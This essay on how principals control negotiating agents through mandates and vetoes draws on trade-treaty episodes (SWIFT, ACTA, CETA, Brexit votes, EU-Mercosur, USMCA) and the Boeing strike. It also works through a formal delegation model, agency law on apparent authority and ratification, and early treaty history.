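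The refusal brought more supervision. But *SWIFT agreement adopted by the European Parliament*, from the digital rights group EDRi, criticises the members for abandoning the position on privacy they had taken in February. These assessments may both be right. In July the members again had a single text in front of them, and a second refusal would have prolonged what Pop calls a six-month "security gap".

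The Parliament's other well-known refusal, of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), did not lead to a better agreement. ACTA set common rules for enforcing copyright, patents and trademarks. The EU and 22 of its member states signed it in January 2012, and large street protests followed. The Commission asked the Court of Justice whether ACTA was compatible with EU law and urged the Parliament to wait for the answer, but on 4 July the Parliament refused consent by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. Nobody renegotiated the text. Only Japan ratified it, and it never came into force.

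The difference lay largely in what each side would lose without a deal. The US Treasury wanted European bank data and could not get it on the same scale without an agreement, so it had a reason to return with better terms. Refusing ACTA left existing law in place, which most of its opponents preferred. They could accept having no agreement, but they had no means of making the other countries negotiate again.

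### One region and a Canadian trade agreement

CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, needed approval from many more bodies. In June 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, wanted only the EU's own institutions to decide on it. National governments objected, and within days the Commission proposed a "mixed" agreement, which each member state must also ratify. Belgium's constitution requires the consent of all its regional and community parliaments. Wallonia, with about 3.6 million people, could therefore stop an agreement for the whole EU, and on 14 October its parliament voted 46 to 16 against letting Belgium sign.

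The governments had planned to sign CETA at a summit with Canada on 27 October. Kuijper (2017), in *Post-CETA*, calculates that this left national parliaments three and a half months, minus a month of summer recess in most countries, to examine more than 200 pages and many annexes. He argues that they could only rubber-stamp the agreement, and he believes Paul Magnette, the head of the Walloon government, who complained of too much pressure. Kuijper's support for Magnette on this point is more persuasive because Kuijper is a former senior trade lawyer at the Commission who thinks regional parliaments should have no veto over trade agreements.

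Canada's trade minister, Chrystia Freeland, walked out of the talks on 21 October. Canada had already agreed that year to a rewritten investment chapter and to several governments' late requests. Six days later Belgium's governments settled their differences, and Canada and the EU signed the agreement on 30 October. Wallonia obtained written assurances, including on agriculture, and a promise that Belgium would ask the Court of Justice about the planned investment tribunals. The main text stayed the same, but the signatories added a joint document on how to interpret it, along with 38 statements.

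Romania and Bulgaria withheld their support until Canada promised to lift its visa requirements for their citizens, which Kuijper calls blackmail. Where an agreement needs everyone's approval, a ratifier can demand an unrelated concession in return for its vote, even if it has no complaint about the text. Unanimity gives each member of a collective principal more power than a majority vote on a mandate would, but it also lets one member block what all the others want. When the Council voted by majority on the mandate for the American talks in 2019, it outvoted France.

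### A majority against every option

In 2019 the British House of Commons voted three times against the agreement on leaving the EU. Under a law passed the year before, the government could not ratify the agreement without the House's approval. The table shows those votes and some of the votes on alternatives.

| Date in 2019 | What members voted on | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | The withdrawal agreement, with a declaration on future relations | 202 | 432 |
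| 12 March | The same package, with further assurances from the EU | 242 | 391 |
| 13 March | Rejecting departure without an agreement | 321 | 278 |
| 29 March | The withdrawal agreement alone | 286 | 344 |
| 1 April | A customs union with the EU | 273 | 276 |
| 1 April | A referendum to confirm any agreement | 280 | 292 |

Members rejected the agreement for opposite reasons. Some wanted a cleaner break and expected Britain to leave without a deal or with a different one. Others hoped for closer ties or for a second referendum in which voters might choose to stay. Each camp had a different view of what would follow a rejection, and each could believe that voting no would bring the outcome it preferred closer, although they could not all be right.

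On 27 March the House had rejected all eight alternatives put to it. A body can reject every option even if each of its members is consistent. If three groups of equal size each support only their own favourite, every option loses by two to one. Prime Minister Theresa May could therefore learn from the votes what the House would not accept, but not what agreement to ask the EU for, and even an agent eager to satisfy the House would have had trouble working out how.

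The EU postponed Britain's departure twice that spring, and May resigned. Her successor, Boris Johnson, obtained new terms for Northern Ireland in October, although the EU had insisted for months that it would not reopen the agreement. A newly elected House approved the revised agreement in January 2020. The House's earlier refusals had changed the terms, but members who had voted no in the hope of closer ties with the EU got a more distant relationship than the one they had rejected.

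### Voting after the agreement has begun

The European Commission's negotiations with Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, members of the South American trade bloc Mercosur, produced two overlapping agreements. The Partnership Agreement covers political cooperation as well as trade and needs ratification by all 27 EU member states. The Interim Trade Agreement needs approval only at EU level, but it contains essentially the same trade obligations, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application* (2026).

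With two texts, no regional parliament could hold up the tariff cuts as Wallonia had done. *Judicial Control of the European Union and the Member States' Trade* (Eckes, 2024) describes a similar approach elsewhere, with the Commission leaving investment protection out of the negotiating directives so that the EU can conclude the rest alone. An agent can therefore determine who gets to vote on an agreement by choosing what to include in it.

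The Council authorised signature and provisional application on 9 January 2026. Twelve days later, according to the European Parliament's *EU-Mercosur*, the Parliament voted 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreements comply with the EU treaties. If the Court finds they do not, they cannot enter into force unless the parties amend them or the EU changes its treaties. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The European Parliament halts the EU-MERCOSUR agreement in court* stresses that the request concerns the agreements' legality, not their political or economic merits. The Parliament has postponed its vote on whether to approve the agreement until it has the Court's opinion.

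In late February the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the trade agreement would apply provisionally without the Parliament's approval. President Emmanuel Macron of France called this "bad manners" towards the Parliament, according to AP's *The EU will 'provisionally implement' a trade deal with South American bloc* (2026). The announcement also departed from what Weiß describes as normal practice, in which the Council starts provisional application only after the Parliament has consented. The treaty gives this decision to the Council alone.

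The agreement has applied since 1 May. Poland asked the Court to suspend it, but on 29 September the Court's vice-president dismissed the request because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely. He did not decide whether the Council had acted lawfully, and Poland's main case continues. The opinion the Parliament requested could take until early 2028, according to MercoPress's *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026).

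The SWIFT agreement had been in force for ten days when the Parliament refused it. The Mercosur trade agreement may have applied for nearly two years by the time the Parliament votes on it. A refusal in 2028 would bring back tariffs that importers and exporters had stopped paying, whereas one in January 2026 would have left tariffs unchanged.

So far this does not seem to have made refusal much harder. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, told members of the Parliament that EU exports to Mercosur had grown by 9% in the first four months, according to Infobae's *Las exportaciones de la Unión Europea al Mercosur subieron un 9%* (2026). But in Brazil's figures for the first six months, imports from the EU rose by only 4%, compared with 9% for imports from the rest of the world, according to Exame's *Acordo UE-Mercosul pode ser refúgio contra tarifas de Trump e China* (2026). The tariff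 cuts are phased in over as long as 16 years, so companies will probably have more to lose each year. Exame reported on 3 December 2026 that the two sides' ministers were about to hold the first meeting of the trade councils set up under the agreement, while the Court was still examining both texts.

A parliament's vote against ratification can have no effect if someone else has to act on it. Most of CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, has applied provisionally since September 2017. In 2020 the parliament of Cyprus voted against ratifying it, but the Cypriot government did not notify the EU that ratification had failed, and the agreement continued to apply.

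### Getting a second draft

A ratifier who cannot amend a text may still be able to send the negotiators back. In November 2018, the United States, Mexico and Canada signed the USMCA, a trade agreement to replace NAFTA. It qualified for the quick vote without amendments that Congress had promised under Trade Promotion Authority, but the timetable for that vote starts only when the president submits the bill. Democrats had just won control of the House of Representatives, and its Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, made it clear that her party wanted changes first.

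President Trump said he would withdraw from NAFTA so that Congress would have to choose between the new agreement and none at all, but he never gave formal notice. A group of House Democrats spent months negotiating with the US Trade Representative, and the three countries signed an amending protocol on 10 December 2019. The protocol created a procedure for investigating labour abuses at individual factories and stopped governments from blocking dispute panels. It also deleted a rule giving makers of certain complex medicines ten years of protection from competitors. The House then approved the agreement by 385 votes to 41, and the Senate by 89 to 10.

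By withholding its vote, Congress had gained something close to a power of amendment without ever rejecting the agreement. This worked partly because the other two countries wanted to secure access to the American market. The rule on medicines was also easy to delete because US negotiators had asked for it. The changes were harder for Mexico, whose senate had approved the original text in June and had to vote again on a version with stricter labour enforcement.

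Machinists at Boeing, an aircraft maker, had to refuse a proposed contract outright. In September 2024 their union's leaders recommended a four-year contract with a 25% pay rise. It covered about 33,000 workers, and 94.6% of those who voted rejected it. Under the union's rules, the contract would still have taken effect unless two-thirds also voted to strike, and 96% did.

In October, 64% of voting members rejected a second offer, which included a 35% raise. On 4 November, after 53 days on strike, 59% voted to accept a 38% raise and a $12,000 bonus, four times the bonus in the first offer. Boeing did not restore the traditional pension that many strikers wanted.

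Boeing put average pay before the strike at about $75,600 a year, so a typical worker lost roughly $11,000 in wages. The larger bonus offset $9,000 of this, and by the contract's last year the worker could expect to earn about $10,000 a year more than under the first offer. Refusing paid off for those who could manage more than seven weeks without wages, and the last month without company health insurance. Some who voted yes in November may have liked the contract no better than those who voted no, but had run out of savings. The final vote is therefore only limited evidence that members were satisfied.

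### Conditions announced before the vote

The European Parliament has developed a more efficient way to tell negotiators what it wants than waiting for a bad draft and rejecting it. It has no formal part in writing the Commission's negotiating directives, but Uyar Okcu describes an established practice of adopting a resolution before the Council authorises the talks. In the resolution, the Parliament signals what it will require for its approval, and may call for binding rules on human rights, the environment or labour. Some political scientists regard the resolution as a *surrogate mandate*.

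The Parliament can follow up during the talks. Under a 2010 agreement with the Commission, as Weiß explains, the Commission must take the Parliament's views into account as far as possible. It must also tell the Parliament whether and how it has included those views in the text, and if not, why not. The Commission remains free to disagree, because a surrogate mandate has no legal force. The Parliament's wishes carry weight because it might refuse consent.

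The Parliament's resolution of September 2009 did not stop the Council from approving the SWIFT agreement that November, but negotiators took the Parliament's conditions more seriously after it vetoed the agreement. The Parliament's rejection of ACTA had a similar effect on other talks. The Commission was negotiating CETA at the time, and after the vote it dropped draft clauses on internet providers that repeated ACTA's wording.

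The fullest evidence of this anticipatory effect comes from Uyar Okcu's study of CETA, which uses official documents and news agency reports. The Parliament adopted a resolution setting out its expectations in June 2011, two years after the talks began. Uyar Okcu finds that pressure from the Parliament and the member governments changed the Commission's initial position on investment and intellectual property. Because both pressed the Commission on these subjects, the study cannot show how much the Parliament would have achieved alone. These were also two of the most controversial subjects in the talks, so the effect may be much smaller on a routine chapter, such as one about customs forms.

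An agent can also prepare for a vote without changing what it negotiates with the other side. The EU introduced safeguards for its farmers, which Infobae describes as key to persuading the governments and members of the Parliament who doubted the Mercosur agreement. MercoPress also mentions a €45 billion reserve to compensate farmers. Such measures can make an agreement acceptable to the people who vote on it without necessarily giving them more say over its terms.

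### How blunt is the veto?

Critics of ratification can fairly object that a single yes-or-no vote doesn't show which clause is unacceptable and may come too late to change anything easily. Wallonia's parliament, for example, could delay the signing and win assurances, but it could not rewrite an agreement that others had finished negotiating two years earlier.

The criticism is less convincing where the ratifier and the agent expect to deal with each other again, because much of the veto's influence then comes well before the vote. The Commission will need the Parliament's consent for the next agreement too, so it has reason to consider the Parliament's resolutions and past refusals. Kerremans and Coremans found that the Commission also organised extra meetings for national governments to reduce the risk of a failed ratification.

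That influence depends on the agent knowing what the ratifier will accept. Boeing's workers had asked for a 40% rise and their old pension, but their leaders still recommended a contract that almost all the workers rejected. No option had a majority in the House of Commons, so the prime minister had no acceptable agreement to anticipate. A ratifier can avoid this problem by announcing clear conditions, but it has then largely written a mandate.

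The agent must also believe that the ratifier might refuse. The Parliament's resolutions carried more weight after February 2010 because it had just shown that it would refuse. If it never did so again, the Commission could reasonably start to treat its conditions as requests. Provisional application also weakens the threat, because it makes refusal harder. The Parliament may still vote down the Mercosur agreement in 2028, but the Commission had less reason to fear that vote once it could put the agreement into effect first.

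## A model of limits set in advance against a veto at the end

Economists use small mathematical models to separate the effects of mandates and vetoes, which real trade talks usually combine. The model below is a standard example. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov 2004) traces it to a 1982 paper by Crawford and Sobel on communication between people with different aims.

### One engineer and one number

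The pump company sends an engineer to negotiate a maintenance contract for a new machine. The only term is how many hours of maintenance the company will buy each year. The company considers every number from 0 to 100 equally likely to be the right one, taking the price into account. The engineer has inspected the machine and knows the right number, but he would like 10 hours more because extra maintenance makes his job easier. The maintenance firm will sell any amount. Without a contract, the company gets no maintenance.

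Let 1 stand for 100 hours. The right outcome *x* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The principal wants *x* and the agent wants *x* + *b*, where *b* is the agent's bias, set to 0.1 in this example. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and what it wants, so missing by 20 hours is four times as bad as missing by 10. The no-deal outcome is 0.

If a distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *d*, its square is *d*²/3 on average. The calculations use no other fact about averages.

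Under a fixed instruction, the company orders the engineer to buy exactly 50 hours. The distance between 1/2 and *x* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2, so the expected loss is (1/2)²/3 = 1/12. This is the lowest the company can achieve without using what the engineer knows.

**A free hand.** The engineer buys *x* + *b*. He misses the company's wish by *b* every time, so the loss is *b*².

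**A ceiling.** The company lets the engineer buy any amount up to 1 − *b*, or 90 hours. If *x* is below 1 − 2*b*, he can still buy *x* + *b*, and the company loses *b*². If *x* is higher, he buys the maximum. The ceiling lies in the middle of these remaining cases, so the miss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *b*, and the average loss is *b*²/3. The expected loss is

(1 − 2*b*)·*b*² + 2*b*·*b*²/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3

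for any *b* up to 1/2. No other ceiling does better. Raising it slightly helps the company when *x* is above the ceiling and hurts it when the engineer uses the extra room although *x* is below. These effects cancel out when the ceiling is in the middle of the cases where it binds. With a ceiling of *c*, those cases run from *c* − *b* to 1, and the middle is *c* only if *c* = 1 − *b*.

**A veto.** The company sets no limit, but the purchasing director finds out *x* before she decides. She accepts any contract that is at least as close to *x* as no contract would be, which means anything up to 2*x*. If *x* is at least *b*, the engineer can bring back *x* + *b* and she approves it. If *x* is smaller, he brings back 2*x*, the most she will accept, and misses by *x*. The expected loss is

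(1 − *b*)·*b*² + *b*·*b*²/3 = *b*² − 2*b*³/3

The ceiling does better than the veto because it binds twice as often. It restrains the engineer whenever *x* is in the top 2*b* of the range, while the veto restrains him only when *x* is in the bottom *b*. Where either one binds, it reduces the average loss from *b*² to *b*²/3.

| Method | Expected loss | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction of 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
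| Free hand | *b*² | 0.0100 | 0.1600 |
| Ceiling of 1 − *b* | *b*² − 4*b*³/3 | 0.0087 | 0.0747 |
| Veto by a ratifier who learns *x* | *b*² − 2*b*³/3 | 0.0093 | 0.1173 |

With the small bias, the choice between a ceiling and a veto hardly matters. The typical miss, measured as the square root of the loss, is 10 hours with a free hand, 9.7 with the veto, 9.3 with the ceiling and 29 with the fixed instruction. A company with a nearly loyal agent should mainly avoid instructions so rigid that the agent cannot use his knowledge.

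With the large bias, however, the engineer wants 40 hours too many. If he is free to choose the hours, the result is worse than under the fixed instruction, which uses no judgment. The veto does not restrain him enough to change that. Only the ceiling beats the fixed instruction, and by a small margin.

### Using both

A company can set the ceiling and also keep the veto. As long as *b* is no more than 1/3, they bind in different cases, the veto when the machine needs little maintenance and the ceiling when it needs a lot. Their savings therefore add up:

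*b*·*b*²/3 + (1 − 3*b*)·*b*² + 2*b*·*b*²/3 = *b*² − 2*b*³

At *b* = 0.1 the expected loss is 0.0080, lower than with either method alone.

With a larger bias, the ceiling and the veto begin to overlap. At *b* = 0.4, a ceiling of 60 hours and a veto together give a loss of 0.0393, about half that of the ceiling alone. The company can reduce the loss slightly further, to 0.0370, by raising the ceiling to 67 hours. The director now blocks the worst contracts for machines that need little maintenance, so the company no longer has to allow for them when it sets the ceiling. Meunier and Nicolaïdis described a similar trade-off between early and late control in EU trade policy.

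### A need outside the expected range

Suppose the manufacturer discovers a fault, and the machine needs 150 hours of maintenance. The engineer learns this, but the company wrote its instructions believing the machine could need at most 100 hours. The engineer's bias is 10 hours, so he now wants to buy 160.

| Method | Hours bought | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction of 50 hours | 50 | 1.00 |
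| Ceiling of 90 hours | 90 | 0.36 |
| Veto, and the director learns that *x* is 1.5 | 160 | 0.01 |
| Veto, and the director still believes that *x* is 0.5 | none | 2.25 |

The ceiling leaves the company 60 hours short. A director who has heard about the fault approves 160 hours, because the alternative is no maintenance. A director who still thinks the machine needs 50 hours rejects the contract, because she would rather have no maintenance than more than three times what she thinks is needed. Her refusal does over six times as much damage as the ceiling.

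The figure of 2.25 assumes that the engineer asks for 160 hours whatever she believes. If he knows her beliefs, he can ask for 100, which she considers no worse than having no contract. She accepts, and the loss is 0.25, less than under the ceiling. An agent that can predict its principal's mistakes may therefore protect her from some of them, although the same skill would help it exploit her.

A surprise in which *x* is 1.5 needs only about a one in 500 chance of happening to make the informed veto better overall than the ceiling. The ceiling's advantage in ordinary cases is only 0.0007, while its disadvantage when *x* is 1.5 is 0.35. This conclusion relies entirely on the director recognising the surprise. Keeping the ceiling as well as the veto would prevent the disastrous refusal, since a director who believes 50 hours is right would accept 90, but it would not solve the ceiling's own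 problem, because the engineer still could not buy more than 90 hours.

### Where the no-deal outcome lies

The ceiling's lead over the informed veto in ordinary cases depends on the no-deal outcome being at the bottom of the range. Suppose the company already has a contract for 50 hours, which will continue if the director refuses the new one. With *b* = 0.1, the veto now binds whenever the machine needs between 40 and 60 hours. That is a fifth of all cases, the same share as for the ceiling, so the veto's expected loss falls to 0.0087, equal to the ceiling's. The result is the same for any existing contract between 10 and 90 hours.

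A bad enough no-deal outcome makes the veto useless. If the company would also lose its warranty when talks failed, and this was as bad as being another 10 hours short, the no-deal outcome would be −0.1. The director would then accept the engineer's favourite contract whatever the machine needed. The loss would be 0.0100, the same as with a free hand, while the loss under the ceiling would still be 0.0087.

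The engineer's tactic of offering the most that the ratifier will accept comes from research on public spending. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analysed what happens when one party controls which proposal goes to a vote. The worse the outcome if voters refuse, the further the proposal can be from what they want.

School budgets in Oregon provided a test of the model. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's proposed levy, the amount the district could spend often fell to zero or very little. From 1987 to 1990, it fell only to the previous year's level. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of a rejection.

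The protection a veto gives may not last if the proposer can keep making new proposals. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals to a legislature, which votes on each one against whatever the previous votes have left in place. Under fairly broad conditions, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the voters look ahead. A single ratifier like the purchasing director is safer because she can guarantee herself the original no-deal outcome by refusing everything, whereas no single legislator can stop a majority from changing the status quo.

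### What the ratifier knows

The director in the table learned *x* without effort. If she has to guess it from the engineer's proposal, the veto becomes much less attractive.

Suppose the engineer brings back a contract for 20 hours. If she takes this at face value, she concludes that the machine needs 10, which makes 20 hours no worse than nothing. But if she always approves 20 hours, the engineer will also ask for 20 when the machine needs only 5, or none. She can then infer from the request that the need is between 0 and 10 hours, with an average of 5, and she would rather refuse. The engineer knows this, so he has to choose among fewer proposals that she will believe. He asks for too much in some cases and too little in others. On average his requests are no closer to what the company wants, and the variation makes both of them worse off.

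This is why Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that keeping a veto typically harms the principal unless the conflict with the agent is extreme. Mylovanov restates the result for the model used here, where, with a no-deal outcome of 0, a free hand is better than a veto by a ratifier who doesn't know *x* whenever the bias is 1/3 or less. At *b* = 0.1, the veto is slightly better than a free hand if the director learns *x*, and worse if she does not.

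The ceiling also beats the uninformed veto. An uninformed ratifier adds no knowledge, so the final contract can depend only on what the engineer chooses to propose. Her veto amounts to a list of contracts he can get. The company could have given him the same list as a mandate, and in this model no list is better than a simple ceiling. This argument doesn't apply to an informed ratifier, because she brings new information.

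*Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, by Anthony Marino, reaches the opposite conclusion from Dessein in a different setting. Here the agent proposes projects that may be of low quality. If the prospect of a veto makes him drop bad projects he would otherwise carry out, and bad projects are common enough, a veto works better than letting him decide alone, however much he and the principal disagree. The conclusions seem to differ because the veto makes the agent's proposals less precise in Dessein's setting but deters some bad proposals in Marino's. A company that mainly fears worthless contracts therefore has more reason to keep a veto than one that fears slightly oversized ones.

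Mylovanov shows that a ratifier who knows only what can be inferred from the proposal can still do as well as the best ceiling, provided the principal sets the no-deal outcome at 1 − *b*. The pump company could do this by first signing a standing contract for 90 hours that takes effect unless the director approves another. If the engineer brings back 60 hours, the director infers that the machine needs 50, prefers 60 to 90, and approves. If he asks for more than 90, she can refuse, and he gains nothing. A mistaken refusal also does less harm. When the machine needed 150 hours, refusing would have left the company with 90 hours and a loss of 0.36 instead of 2.25.

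This arrangement has two drawbacks. The principal must control what happens if there is no deal, which a parliament voting on a trade agreement seldom does. She must also be unable to amend the proposal, and in this model she benefits from being limited to accepting or rejecting it. If the director could cut 60 hours to 50 after working out what the machine needed, the engineer would ask for 70 next time, and she could no longer trust his requests.

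Legislatures may benefit from the same restriction. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) compares a veto to the "closed rule", which lets members approve or reject a committee's bill but not amend it. Mylovanov notes that Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) found this rule can serve a legislature better than the alternatives. The committee has more reason to use its expertise if the full chamber cannot rewrite its bill.

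An agent may be as uncertain about the ratifier's preferences as she is about *x*. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, by Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, models a proposer who does not know what the person with the veto wants. He usually does better by offering her several options than a single text, which she might refuse. The more their interests are likely to differ, the more choice he gives her. A ratifier can therefore gain a good deal by keeping her wishes to herself, and in some cases she gets her favourite outcome. The director has no such advantage if her engineer knows exactly what she will accept.

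### What the agent wants and what he has to find out

A simple ceiling works well partly because the engineer always wants too much by the same small amount. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Holmström with proving in 1977 that in this case the principal should let the agent choose anything within one unbroken range. Holmström developed the idea in *On The Theory of Delegation*, and later economists relaxed his assumptions. Melumad and Shibano let the bias change with *x*. They found that a single range was still best if the bias changed only a little, but that offering just two options was better if it changed a lot. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the best set of permitted decisions for a much wider class of problems and confirmed that a single range is best when the parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

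Under a ceiling, the company gains nothing from the engineer's knowledge if he doesn't care what the machine needs. An engineer paid for each hour of maintenance sold would always buy the maximum, so the best ceiling would be 50 hours, with the same loss of 1/12 as the fixed instruction. An informed veto would do worse, because the engineer would always ask for 2*x* and leave the company no better off than without a contract. But Hu and Lei find that a veto can be the best way to control an agent whose wishes do not depend on *x*, if the principal is more averse than the agent to the risks of departing from the status quo. Attitudes to risk can therefore also reverse the order in the table.

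The engineer also knew *x* from the start. Ball and Gao ask what happens if he has to spend effort finding out, and may fail. An engineer who has not inspected the machine will want about 60 hours, the average need plus his bias. If the bias is small enough, the company should forbid contracts around 60 hours while allowing larger and smaller ones up to a ceiling. Without inspecting, he must then choose a number he thinks is too high or too low, so he has more reason to inspect. For some levels of inspection effort, the company even prefers a slightly biased engineer to one with no bias. The contract he would choose without inspecting differs from the one the company would choose, so the company loses less by forbidding it.

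Such a rule would look odd in a real mandate, and a loyal engineer who had tried and failed to inspect the machine would resent it. But it shows a weakness in the simple comparison, because a mandate affects what an agent bothers to learn as well as what it may sign. A very tight mandate gives the agent little reason to learn anything.

### The Commission, the Council and the Parliament

The maintenance firm in this model sells whatever the engineer asks for, and one company gives the orders. A trade agreement, however, needs the consent of another country and of several institutions at home. In *The Treaty of Lisbon and European Union Trade Policy*, Crombez and Van Gestel (2011) modelled the EU's procedure with the other country and each institution as separate players. Every player has a favourite point on a line, which might measure how far an agreement opens trade, and prefers outcomes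 closer to that point. Their model follows the EU's real order of events, with some simplifications. After the Commission proposes a mandate, only one member government may propose an amendment, which needs the support of all the others. Once the Council has approved the mandate, the Commission makes the other country a single offer within its limits.

In the model, rejecting the mandate or the agreement leaves existing policy in place. Each player knows what the others want, so each can work out what will happen later and act accordingly.

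In an invented example, existing policy is 0 and the Commission's favourite is 0.9. The other country wants even freer trade than that. The governments' favourites range from 0.2 to 0.7, and the government whose vote decides the qualified majority wants 0.4. It will accept anything up to 0.8, which is as far from 0.4 as existing policy is. If the Council could only vote at the end, the Commission would bring back 0.8. But every government prefers 0.7 to 0.8, so they would unanimously amend any mandate that led to 0.8. The Commission therefore proposes a mandate with a limit of 0.7 and negotiates an agreement at 0.7.

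If the Parliament, whose favourite is 0.3, gains the right to refuse, it will accept nothing above 0.6, so the Commission negotiates 0.6. The veto protects the Parliament from 0.7, which it would have liked less than existing policy, but leaves it exactly as well off as with no agreement.

Crombez and Van Gestel conclude that the Council's mandate is equivalent to a right to amend the agreement, although no one can practically amend the text once the talks are over. The Commission then picks the agreement it likes best from those the mandate allows. The need for the Parliament's consent only reduces the number of agreements that everyone can accept. The Council's power to amend through the mandate is weaker than it sounds, because the mandate requires unanimity. A government whose preferred policy is 0.2 would rather keep existing policy than accept 0.6, but it cannot change the mandate if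 others disagree.

The model assumes that everyone knows everything, which is hard to reconcile with how the Council writes mandates. In the model, the Commission always proposes a mandate that the governments have no reason to change. But in 2019 the governments added duties to study and consult to the mandate for talks with the United States, which would be pointless if everyone already knew the answers. Crombez and Van Gestel accept that real mandates also help the Commission and the governments learn what the other side wants. They thought it was too early to test their theory, because the EU had concluded only one trade agreement, with South Korea, since the Treaty of Lisbon.

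In the model, the Commission can also use the mandate to bargain with the other country. If that country can choose the terms, the Commission can ask the Council for a narrower mandate that excludes every agreement the country prefers to the Commission's favourite. The other country must then accept the Commission's favourite or get no agreement. According to Crombez and Van Gestel, the Parliament's veto adds nothing to the Commission's bargaining strength because the mandate already provides all it needs. This works only if the other country knows what the mandate allows and believes that the Council will not loosen it.

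## Whether limits and refusals bind the other side

The engineer in the model could not buy more hours than his ceiling allowed, but a real agent can sign a contract that exceeds its ceiling. The other side may still be able to hold the principal to that contract, depending largely on what the other side knew, or should have known, about the agent's limits.

### When a forbidden contract is binding

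Suppose the pump company tells its buyer to pay no more than $4.00 a bearing, but he signs at $4.20. He has no *actual authority* to do so, because the American Law Institute's Restatement requires him to reasonably believe, based on what the company has told him, that it wants the purchase.

The seller may still be able to enforce the contract, because the buyer may have had *apparent authority*. An agent has this when the other side reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. If the company made the buyer its purchasing manager and paid for earlier orders he had signed, the seller could reasonably assume that he was free to agree on a price. The company would then owe the extra $2,000.

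The buyer cannot create this authority just by claiming to have it. The seller's belief must also be reasonable, which it would not be if the seller had read the company's instructions to the buyer. Even if the company keeps its role secret and the seller thinks the buyer is purchasing for himself, the company cannot rely on private instructions that give the buyer less authority than the seller would have expected him to have if the company's role had been known.

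An agent has a duty to obey lawful instructions, so the company can claim its loss from the buyer. The claim may not be worth much if the contract was large and the buyer has little money.

Changing the agent's instructions during the talks creates a similar risk. A principal can end an agent's actual authority by telling the agent, but apparent authority lasts until the other side can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. A company that dismisses its purchasing agent should therefore tell the seller the same day.

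Like a ceiling, the director's right to approve the contract may not protect the company if the seller does not know about it, because a buyer who appears free to sign may bind the company before the director can refuse. However, the company gives away much less by revealing that the director must approve than by revealing the ceiling. A seller who knows that the ceiling is $4.00 has little reason to offer $3.90, but the need for approval does not reveal anything about price. The company could compromise by announcing that the buyer cannot sign for more than $45,000. The seller could not then enforce a contract at $4.60 a bearing, but the company would still have no protection between $4.00 and $4.50.

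### Approving what the agent had no authority to sign

If the buyer had neither actual nor apparent authority, the company may refuse the contract or keep it. Agency lawyers use the word "ratification" only for the decision to keep it. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* defines ratification as a principal's affirmation of an earlier act, which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. A director who approves an unsigned draft is making the contract, not ratifying it in this legal sense.

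DeMott's *Ratification* explains that to ratify, a principal must know all the material facts, and her consent must identify the conduct she is accepting. In a 2008 Colorado case, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that by doing so he had ratified the settlement. The court would not accept this without further investigation, because the client had signed nothing stating that taking the fund's money would ratify the settlement.

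The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, similarly requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. But the Restatement protects only a principal who did not realise that she lacked important facts. If she approves knowing that she has not seen everything, she may have accepted the risk.

This condition does little to help a director who signs thirty drafts without reading them. She makes those contracts herself by signing them, and she is generally bound even by clauses she never read. The law requires her to know more when she approves an unauthorised contract after the fact than when she signs a draft.

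The right to ratify can be unfair to the other side, and DeMott compares it to an option. Suppose a company's buyer agrees, without authority, to pay $4.20 a bearing. If the market price rises to $4.60 before the company decides, it can ratify and save 40 cents a bearing. If the price falls to $3.80, it can refuse and buy elsewhere. Meanwhile the seller may have turned away other customers.

Legal systems limit this advantage in different ways. In the United States, the seller can withdraw at any time before ratification, while in England a later ratification overrides the withdrawal. German law lets the seller demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. Belgian law sets no deadline, although a long silence may count as ratification. Keeping the goods can also be evidence of consent, so a principal that discovers an unauthorised contract risks ratifying it by accepting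 the delivery before deciding.

Most legal systems also stop the principal from ratifying only the parts of an agreement she likes. The company could not keep the price and reject the clause about next year's bearings.

### From envoys' signatures to free ratification

Treaty-making once followed the private law of agency closely. An envoy carried *full powers*, a document in which his ruler authorised him to negotiate and sign. According to Szymański's Polish history of treaty ratification, *Instytucja ratyfikacji umów międzynarodowych i konsekwencje zmiany jej charakteru prawnego* (2012), a ruler in the seventeenth century and most of the eighteenth had a duty to ratify what his envoy had signed. The only generally recognised reason to refuse was that the envoy had exceeded his instructions.

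As early as 561, the emperor Justinian and the Persian king Chosroes agreed in a treaty to accept what their envoys had promised, according to *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties*. Rulers also took hostages to make sure the other side ratified, a practice the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius considered proper.

By the eighteenth century, full powers commonly included the ruler's promise to ratify whatever the envoy agreed to. In an alliance signed at Lisbon in 1703, the envoys themselves promised that their rulers would ratify it. Ratification could be very quick. Spain ratified a boundary treaty with Portugal two days after the signing in January 1750, and Portugal did so 11 days after that. These rulers controlled the terms mainly through the mandate, and ratification confirmed that the envoy had kept to it.

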